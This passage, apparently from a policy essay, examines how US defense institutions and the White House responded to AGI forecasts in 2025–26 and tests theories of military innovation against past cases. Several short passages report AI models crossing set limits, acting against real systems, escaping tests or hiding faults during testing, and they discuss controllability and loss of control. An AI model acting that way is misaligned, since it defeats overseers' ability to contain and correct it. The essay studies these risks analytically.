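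Another group objected that current systems were too unreliable to deserve so much trust. They pointed to invented facts and to models that "fail drastically" in national security work, and wanted human experts to check everything. One respondent thought that people were greatly overestimating the gains from AI and greatly underestimating the risks. Those opinions are compatible because an unreliable system can do a great deal of harm if a commander believes it, and people can worry about that without expecting superintelligence.

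Other respondents thought a true loss of control was improbable, or argued that people could still manage systems that had no will of their own. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which AI models had crossed the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. These incidents somewhat weaken the second argument, since a program can do this without a will of its own. But they fell far short of a permanent loss of control, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask whether badly written test instructions were partly to blame. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, six days after the survey closed, so the answers do not show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

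## What defense institutions have done about AGI

Several people who answered the 2026 survey wrote that the government had no process for responding to a sign of danger from AI. Congress had tried to create a similar process in December 2025, when it ordered a committee of very senior Pentagon officials to plan for AGI. The Pentagon's own leaders spent the following year getting AI into use as quickly as they could. Most of their decisions were responses to capability claims, although a few laws and rules reflected the hazard claim.

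### Section 1535

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress included a revised version in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, which took effect on 18 December. The final text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). It gives the group a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

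The law still mentions AGI among the committee's duties but no longer defines it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI would match people at "any task". A system could easily pass Rounds's test and fail IBM's. The committee can therefore report that AGI is close or far away, and nobody will be able to use the law to prove it wrong.

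Clauses (a) to (c) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee and named its members, who include the second-ranking officer of each service, four under secretaries and the department's AI chief. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. Clause (d) lists six duties, and Congress changed this part of Rounds's bill most.

| Subject | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 | Claim it answers |
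|---|---|---|---|
| AI beyond today's systems | No separate duty | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing it and reducing its risks | Both |
| Paths to AGI | Analyze the current trajectory | Analyze forecasts over several time horizons | Mostly capability |
| Rivals | Assess their progress toward AGI | Assess their likely uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI | Capability |
| Effects on American forces | Analyze military uses and implications | Analyze what advanced AI in Pentagon networks would mean for commanders | Mostly capability |
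| Strategy for adoption | Ethical and policy guardrails, new ways of financing, goals | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails, people's ability to override AI, resources, goals | Both |
| Enemy use of AGI | Develop ways to counter it | Develop ways to counter it | Capability |

Clauses (e) to (g) require the committee to meet at least every three months and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version of the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027. Rounds had proposed the same dates but no minimum number of meetings. Clause (h) defines terms including "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

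Congress took AGI out of the title but gave more attention to loss of control in the text. Rounds had asked for guardrails but not for an assessment of whether anyone could stop the systems. Section 1535 requires the committee to assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", which is close to what people worried about loss of control would ask. But the phrase appears in a passage about commanders keeping authority over their own operations, so the committee could satisfy it without considering an AI system that escapes all human control. The guardrails also need to preserve human decisions only "to the extent practical".

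It is unclear whether the committee exists. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had met the April deadline or held a meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that neither happened. The commentary also notes that Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Even if it started on time and followed the minimum schedule, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members run the armed forces day to day, and they may well hand the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle a disagreement between services.

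Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a March letter for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such requests could help, since Basumallik and colleagues expect the committee's progress to depend on whether members of Congress keep asking about it. Banks suggested topics about competition with China, so his letter pushed the committee toward the capability claim.

### The January strategy

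Three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). In six pages he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race. He does not mention AGI in it, though he refers to a classified annex that might. The strategy starts seven projects:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI.
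- **Agent Network** develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulations. (The name seems to come from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy who thinks he is playing a simulation is commanding a real war.)
- **Open Arsenal** would turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, and the strategy describes it too vaguely for an outsider to know what it involves.
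- **GenAI.mil** offers commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel.
- **Enterprise Agents** applies AI agents to office work.

Each project had to give a first demonstration within six months and report progress monthly. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. An office that refused to share data with the AI chief had seven days to justify the refusal. A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement that was not in a statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. Military exercises that made no real use of AI could lose funding.

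Part of the effort has been carried out. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran most of it, GenAI.mil provides Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The office has also launched Agent Network with the command responsible for the Pacific, and it planned to deploy the first agents for targeting within a year.

In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean getting a system to pursue what people intend. If he meant that, he had considered the hazard claim and decided that it mattered less than the race. But the sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant agreement among offices.

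Militaries have good reasons to move quickly. In Ukraine, both sides have had to change their drones and jammers within weeks as the enemy adapted. Newer AI models often make fewer mistakes, so slow approval can leave soldiers with a less reliable product. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

But Hegseth applied one judgment to very different systems. If a program that summarizes maintenance records makes an error, somebody orders the wrong part, and waiting two years for a better program would be silly. An error by an agent that helps choose targets may kill people before anyone notices it. He gave no estimate of either risk, and how they compare surely depends on what the system does.

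Congress also set a much slower timetable. Section 1533 of the same defense act required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. A model released in February 2026 could be in use by March and wait almost two years for its assessment, by which time its maker would probably have replaced it several times. Basumallik and colleagues contrast Hegseth's memorandum with Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it writes rules for contractors, but they doubt that it will weigh the two evenly.

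### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered that within 180 days every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was already using under a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop the limits. It refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a label usually associated with firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and each side won some of the first court rulings.

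Pentagon officials said they had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but they objected to a private company deciding which lawful missions its product could support. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but have no say in a company's terms of service, and a commander cannot rely on software that a supplier may withhold. However, the argument is about who should have the power to decide, and it does not answer Anthropic's technical objection that current AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person. In 2017, JASON had said much the same about neural networks in weapons.

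The word "lawful" was less reassuring than it sounds. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Basumallik and colleagues explain, this does not mean that a person must control the weapon by hand. A commander may study the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The department can also change or waive the directive, so a contract that permits every lawful use may permit more next year than it does now. (Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days.)

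Anthropic set its limit on autonomous weapons partly because an unreliable weapon may attack the wrong people, whichever side owns it. Its limit on surveillance concerned how a government might use a system that worked as intended. Neither limit had much to do with AGI. But suppliers learned from the dispute that the Pentagon was prepared to punish a company for refusing some military uses, which matters if companies are most likely to notice a danger in their own models.

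### Two kinds of control

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, made much of this approach binding on the military and the intelligence agencies. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, make sure they work, and hold commanders responsible for obeying the law. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single suppliers, while rivals used AI with little concern for human oversight. He gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could bring in the best models from several companies.

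Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, drew particular attention to the phrase "a pattern of conduct," and a supplier can't easily tell in advance how many refusals make a pattern.

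The memorandum also requires that every AI system the agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Loss of control is almost exactly the lack of that ability. On paper, Trump did more about the hazard than Congress did in Section 1535, because he set a requirement while Congress asked for a study. He also told agencies to prioritize research on making AI controllable and called for a test range, if Congress funds it.

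How much this matters will depend on the tests. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until early October to send standard testing methods to the White House, which may keep them secret. The memorandum sets no standard for how sure an agency must be that it can correct a system, and no procedure for when the best available model fails. Its definition of incident response covers worsening performance, lost or leaked data, malfunctions and attacks, but does not clearly cover an AI agent that ignores its limits and finishes the job unusually well.

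Control involves both who gives the orders and whether the machine follows them. A company that can switch off the Pentagon's software threatens the first kind of control, which most of the specific penalties in the memorandum protect. An agency could remove every restriction a supplier had imposed and still be unable to predict what the model would do.

The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had prohibited some uses, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so the public cannot tell which of the old prohibitions survive. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential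 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, said the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

Three days before signing the memorandum, Trump had issued a broader executive order. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he acknowledged that advanced AI made the country stronger but also raised new national security questions. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists classified tests of AI models and better cyber defense among the order's measures. These measures deal mainly with what an enemy or criminal might do with a capable model, so they respond to a capability claim, though the tests could also reveal what a model does without instructions.

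### The next defense act

Trump's memorandum also required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 by early September and review it every year. Congress also sought to influence those rules. Its bills for the fiscal 2027 defense act would do more to address the behavior of AI systems than Section 1535 does, but less to address AGI.

With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, tried to keep AGI in the law. Its list of proposals, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), includes two on AGI. One would have the Pentagon's annual report on China assess that country's progress toward AGI, and the other would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI. The Senate Armed Services Committee extended the China report to 2032, but the AI section of its bill summary does not mention AGI.

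That summary does include much more detailed rules for autonomous weapons and AI. The bill would write the Pentagon's review of these systems into statute, with standards for human judgment, required tests, prohibited uses and a central collection of incident reports. It would also require a study of whether soldiers lose essential skills when they rely on AI, which is a modest version of RAND's worry that people might come to depend on systems they no longer understand. The committee also wants the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", and would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

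The House version, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains a similar mixture: a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents, a framework for deploying new models rapidly, and an update of the policy on autonomous weapons. The House would allow a year for that update, four times as long as Trump did, but would specify more of what the new policy must contain, including ways to identify who can authorize an attack and who can stop it.

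Incident reporting may prove the most useful of these measures. People who think AGI is decades away can support it because ordinary AI systems fail too, and the reports would accumulate even if the steering committee never meets. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and provisions often disappear at that stage. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged them to keep strong protections.

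### "Super intelligence"

In July and August 2026, AI models crossed their limits and acted against real computer systems, giving the hazard claim its first vivid examples. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working out secret safety measures with the companies, while lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc". Secrecy may be sensible for some of these measures, since a public description could help someone defeat them, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the measures are substantial.

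On 29 September Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" and announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The order directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The Pentagon accordingly renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's programs and contracts continue as before. Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes".

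*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasted the president's use of the phrase with its original meaning. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for a machine far better than people at nearly everything, which did not yet exist. The executive order applies the term to the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it now officially includes a program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts thought the label more aspirational than accurate.

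Officials similarly kept the word "nanotechnology" after setting aside Eric Drexler's machines, but this change happened much faster. In December 2025 Congress was too cautious to put AGI in the name of a committee, and nine months later the president applied a stronger term, "super intelligence," to all AI. The change does not address either kind of claim, and it makes it harder to warn about superintelligence in the older sense. If an officer writes that the department needs a plan for losing control of super intelligence, a reader may reasonably think the officer means the software that schedules repairs.

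### The task force on model control

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to advise on the technology. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) listed two more leaders, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, and noted that the force had no statutory authority. It can persuade companies and agencies, or ask the president to give orders, but it cannot make rules.

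*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Six leading developers had joined the accord. Such a body could draw on people who know the models well and could move faster than a government agency. But it would let competitors under heavy commercial pressure decide how much caution to require of themselves.

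The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three risks. The first is attacks on computers and infrastructure, and the second is biological and other dual-use dangers. Both mostly concern what people might do with AI. The third, "model control and accountability", seems to refer to loss of control, though it might refer to who may hold a powerful model and who is liable for what it does. If the study does cover loss of control, scientists will be examining, at the president's request, a hazard claim that JASON dismissed with little discussion in 2017. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due.

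Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer, has a role in most of these efforts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the department moved its AI office under his in August 2025 to help drive adoption. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* also puts the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, under his direction, alongside DARPA. He receives the monthly reports on Hegseth's seven projects, runs the board that removes barriers to them, has a seat on the AGI committee by law, and helps lead the president's task force.

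Putting so much under one official may keep the offices from working against each other. It also means a warning about loss of control will probably reach someone whose job is to speed up the technology. Andrew Marshall's office had reported separately to the Secretary and had no programs to defend, but Hegseth closed it in 2025 and then restored it at a lower rank.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

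Officials wanted speed mainly because of competition with China, so an agreement with China could change the argument for speed more than another committee would. In September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel responds to a hazard claim, since it would be most useful when something went wrong that neither government intended.

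Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

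The Chinese wording is broader than Bessent's because it applies to AI in general, but it describes a goal rather than a rule that anyone could check. Bessent's version is more specific but doesn't define involvement. If an AI system proposes 100 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, a human has taken part in every decision but has spent an average of only six seconds on each. The American directive on autonomous weapons also doesn't specify how much human judgment is "appropriate".

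Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made a much narrower agreement that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this agreement in its account of their meeting, though it included no way to verify it. The public has mainly Bessent's word for the wider 2026 agreement, so a later official in either country could deny that the leaders made it.

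## Explanations of the record and what each predicts for AGI risk arguments

Civilians started nearly all of the American AI policies of 2025 and 2026. Congress ordered the steering committee on AGI, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote the strategy for speed, and President Trump signed the memorandum requiring military AI to be controllable. Some scholars think armed forces seldom change unless civilians start the change. Others think outsiders' orders rarely last, or that cost matters more than who gives the order. Most of this research concerns weapons and ways of fighting, so the predictions about AGI below are extrapolations from it, not the scholars' own forecasts.

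### Orders from outside, careers inside

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) uses two theories to compare Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. According to organization theory, a military protects its routines like any large bureaucracy and rarely innovates on its own. According to balance-of-power theory, a government that fears a rival examines its military's plans more closely and forces changes. In the 1930s, for example, British ministers pressed the Royal Air Force to invest in fighters when many of its leaders preferred bombers. Civilians seldom know enough to redesign a military alone, so they need help from "mavericks", officers with unusual ideas. Griffin's survey of the field, *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), treats this partnership as the core of Posen's theory.

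Posen later argued that militaries adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether civilians will intervene. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he also noted that militaries get few chances to practice their work realistically. This gives officers a decent reason to distrust untested ideas.

If Posen is right, the next rule that really restricts how military AI behaves will come from the White House, Congress or the Secretary's office, probably soon after a public scare. If a military service adopted such a rule first, without pressure, that would be evidence against him. His theory gives little reassurance to people worried about loss of control, because civilians can also push to loosen restrictions, as Hegseth did.

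Stephen Rosen gave civilians much less credit. *Winning the Next War* (Rosen 1994, first published in 1991) argues that armies can prepare for wars unlike the last one. In his account, respected senior officers notice in peacetime that the world has changed and develop a new theory of victory. They turn it into tasks that units can practice, then create a path to promotion for officers who are good at those tasks. A review quoted by the bookseller Fishpond says he found little influence from civilian leaders or from intelligence about enemies.

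The two theories are more compatible than they seem, because both fit the history of US naval aviation. Admiral William Moffett helped Navy pilots reach high rank, which fits Rosen's theory, but Congress also passed a law in 1926 requiring aviators to command the carriers, which fits Posen's.

Loss of control has no obvious theory of victory, since an officer who prevents an accident has no visible result to point to. The Navy solved a similar problem with nuclear reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran its reactor program for more than thirty years, personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors, and made strict safety part of a submariner's career. It helped that reactors gave submarines something the Navy badly wanted.

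Rosen's theory implies that strict control of AI will become routine only in services that promote AI testing and containment specialists to general or admiral. Anyone can check this against promotion lists. But *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), a reassessment of Rosen in Small Wars Journal, notes that such changes often take decades. Most respondents to the 2026 survey expected AGI sooner than that, so this kind of change might come too late.

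### What adoption costs

Michael Horowitz, who helped edit RAND's collection on AGI, puts more weight on price and disruption. He applied his "adoption capacity theory" to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Under this theory, a military adopts an innovation more easily if each unit is cheap and if the innovation doesn't disrupt the organization's idea of its main job or the people with the highest status.

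Horowitz compares two American projects. Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video, threatened no important group of officers and was relatively easy to introduce. The X-47B was a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, but the military did not fund it for production. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance, although a cancelled program usually has several causes. He also thinks the Royal Navy misjudged the aircraft carrier because its admirals were attached to battleships and saw aircraft mainly as spotters for the guns.

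Disruption is hard to measure in advance. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz's study of the spread of suicide bombing used terrorist groups' age to estimate their flexibility, and argued that size was a better measure. The Pentagon is both old and very large, so it should be rigid by either measure.

Horowitz's theory also applies to safety measures. A system for reporting AI incidents costs little and threatens nobody's job. A rule that kept the best available model out of targeting would deprive the department of a capability it has reorganized to get. The theory therefore implies that incident reporting will be running before any safety rule keeps a high-performing system out of service, and the reverse order would be evidence against it.

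In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment, and said that a technical breakthrough was not the same as government adoption. He worried that American companies would lead in AI while their government lagged, and that China might make the same advances later but adopt them faster. The theory is most useful for technology that already works. It does less to explain why DARPA paid for a hafnium trigger that other laboratories could not reproduce.

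### Promises that raise money

Sociologists of expectations study the effects a forecast has before anyone knows whether it is true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give a technology momentum, especially while its practical value is unproven and it still needs funding. A forecast can attract money and allies, who hire people and build laboratories, and the new staff and buildings become reasons to continue. Sometimes this makes the forecast come true. Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of components on a chip, for example, became a target that the chip industry planned around.

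The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype about a technology is often vastly disproportionate to the eventual outcome, and names nanotechnology among the fields that rely heavily on visionary claims. This helps explain how money raised partly on talk of a revolution could go to stain-resistant coatings.

Warnings can have similar effects. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and creating political "lock-in", which makes later changes of course harder. They cite a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a warning about extinction from AI. Showing that a warning influences policy or attracts money does not refute it.

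This explanation is weak because it fits almost any outcome. It can credit a forecast's funding to the appeal of its promise, and blame a lack of funding on a rival's more appealing promise. A more specific prediction is that much of the Pentagon's new spending on "super intelligence" or on controlling AI will turn out to be older work under a new name. Comparing program descriptions in the budget documents before and after the renaming of November 2026 would test this. The prediction would fail if most of the money went to new projects.

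### Danger from a rival

According to securitization theory, developed by scholars known as the Copenhagen School, leaders turn an issue into a security matter by describing it as a threat to survival. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AGI, stresses that the audience must also accept the description and tolerate extraordinary measures. Competition with China makes American audiences receptive to such claims about commercial AI. Security agencies also have an advantage because they can classify information and limit who takes part in the argument.

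A danger to the nation encourages a buildup, as claims about capability do. Governments have a reason to show restraint together when the danger is to all of humanity, but each then has to trust the others. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends treating AI as ordinary risk management instead of looking for threats, in the hope of making it easier for governments to cooperate.

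A harsher critique, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), accuses AI companies and safety organizations of using a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to speed up military AI under lower safety standards. The charge is fair to people who cite the danger as a reason to build faster, but much less fair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* contrasts him with the investor Peter Thiel, who uses similarly apocalyptic language to warn against regulation and argue for military competition.

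Leaders can also misjudge their rival. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two times the United States raced an opponent that was not really racing. Many of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first, but he decided against a crash program in June 1942. In the late 1950s, American experts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to a secret 1961 estimate, the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted this "missile gap", but officials sidelined them.

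Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. They criticize the poor intelligence and the secrecy that protected it. They warn that AI may be especially prone to such mistakes because, as the AI expert Missy Cummings has argued, a rival can easily fake progress. A country may then spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has.

Complacency has also led to mistakes. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Belfield and Ruhl's reassurance about America's lead in AI is now somewhat dated. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, later cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a follower might be only three months behind.

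A false belief about AGI could be dangerous. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AGI, even if the belief is wrong. Miles Brundage warns that a state expecting to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Horowitz thinks such an attack unlikely, because the attacker would have to believe that it knows what to hit and when, that the race ends at AGI, and that reaching AGI second is worthless.

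Securitization theory implies that officials will be most receptive to warnings about loss of control when it is presented as a way of losing to China. An early test will be the Pentagon committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, which the theory predicts will make more concrete recommendations about rivals than about people's ability to override American systems. That result would only weakly support the theory, since Congress asked mostly about capability. A recommendation to limit American systems regardless of what China does would count against the theory more strongly than the predicted result would count for it.

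### The cases side by side

The table labels the five explanations *civilians* (Posen), *careers* (Rosen), *cost* (Horowitz), *promises* (the sociology of expectations) and *rivals* (securitization and mistaken races). It shows the highest level of uptake each claim reached. A dash means nothing clearly belongs in the cell.

| Forecast | Capability claim | Hazard claim | Outcome | Fits | Counts against |
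|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer break-ins, 1967 | Part of the same warning | Rules changed | Came true | Civilians, rivals | Careers |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Rules changed | Studied | Bomb worked, air did not burn | Civilians, rivals | Cost |
| Machine intelligence, 1983 | Funded | – | Dropped, then arrived by another route | Promises, rivals | – |
| Missile shield, 1983 | Funded | Heard | Never deployed | Civilians, promises | Cost |
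| Nuclear winter, 1983 | – | Funded lightly | Still disputed | Cost, rivals | Promises |
| Molecular manufacturing, 1986 | Studied | Heard | No assembler | Promises | Rivals |
| Guided-weapons revolution, 1992 | Funded lightly | Heard | Weapons came, forces changed slowly | Careers, cost | Civilians |
| Army technologies for 2020, 1992 | Studied | – | About a third right | Promises | – |
| Hafnium bomb, 1998 | Funded | – | Independent tests found no effect | Promises | – |
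| Kurzweil's talk to the Army, 2004 | Heard | Heard | Mixed | Cost | Promises |
| AGI, 2025–26 | Rules changed | Funded, with a rule on paper | Unknown | Civilians, rivals | – |

Molecular manufacturing is the hardest case for securitization theory to explain. Neither Admiral Jeremiah's warning nor the Chinese essay on ant robots led to a large program. Fear of a rival may lead to such a program only after officials think the technology is possible. The guided-weapons revolution is a problem for Posen's theory because Rumsfeld, a determined civilian, could not force much change on the services in 2001. Posen could reply that Rumsfeld did not face a frightening enough rival.

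Posen may better explain how the rules on computer security changed, and Rosen how people's behavior changed. The presidential order of 1984 changed the rules quickly, and it came long before the Army created a separate cyber branch in 2014, which seems to count against Rosen. But the networks were still easy to break into in 1997, so the slower work of training and promoting specialists may have been necessary to change what people did.

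The two rows are weaker evidence against Horowitz than they appear. The bomb and the missile shield were both very expensive, but funding research is different from adopting a weapon, and the shield never reached adoption.

### How much the cases can show

Most rows fit more than one explanation, so they give little reason to prefer one over another. Someone else might also fill in the last two columns differently, especially since the outcomes are already known. Suppose that what happened in a case had an 80 percent chance under one explanation and a 60 percent chance under its rival. The case then multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Three independent cases like this would move someone from even odds to about 70 percent confidence in the first explanation. Before AGI, only three hazard claims got beyond the first level of uptake, and they were not fully independent,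 since two involved nuclear weapons and the same department.

The record probably also makes skeptical officials look worse than they were, because people remember right forecasts more often than wrong ones. In a hypothetical case, officials hear 100 bold forecasts, of which 10 are right, and dismiss half of each kind. They dismiss 5 right forecasts and 45 wrong ones, so a tenth of their dismissals are mistakes. If historians remember every right forecast but only one in fifteen of the wrong ones, the record will show that officials dismissed 5 right forecasts and 3 wrong ones, and more than 60 percent of the recorded dismissals will look like mistakes.

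Secrecy could distort the table too, by hiding studies of a hazard, or weapons programs based on forecasts that seem to have been abandoned. Outsiders' access varies over time. Griffin points out that research on military innovation grew quickly because Western armies gave scholars access during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and warns that they may not stay so open.

That research also found that soldiers sometimes solve problems without orders, a kind of change that Posen and Rosen mostly left out. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's finding that good improvisation at the front can reduce the pressure on an army to learn as an institution. Something similar could happen with AI. If a unit finds that its planning software ignores certain limits and works around the fault, its commander may see no reason to report it, and the next unit will have to discover it again.

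### Where AGI differs

Private companies are building the most advanced AI, mostly for civilian customers. In most of the older cases, the predicted technology needed government money, so a skeptical office could stop or slow its development. A skeptical office today can decline to buy a model, but the company will probably build it anyway. "Funded" is therefore a less important level for AGI than it was for the atomic bomb. Horowitz expects commercial technology to spread faster than purely military technology, which would shorten any country's lead and weaken the argument that being first is worth extra risk.

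It also makes older kinds of arms control harder. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military systems recognizable. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other markets. The cartel would give them a role in security that uranium suppliers never had, and a strong interest in how the standards are written.

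AI companies also make many claims about the power and danger of AI. The sociology of expectations is therefore more relevant to AI than it was to nuclear winter, since Carl Sagan was not selling the technology he warned about.

The other large difference is that people can watch current AI systems fail, whereas no one could observe a nuclear winter. Visible progress in AI has already changed attitudes. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, says that until recently strategists could laugh at AI futurists. Visible failures might change officials' attitudes too, as the Eligible Receiver exercise did.

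But small failures are imperfect evidence about large ones. If an agent escapes from a test and is then shut down, the incident shows both that containment can fail and that people can still correct the failure, so worried and confident officials may both feel vindicated. Engineers will also fix the faults they can see, so after many repairs the remaining faults may be mostly ones that appear only in more capable systems or that a system hides during testing.
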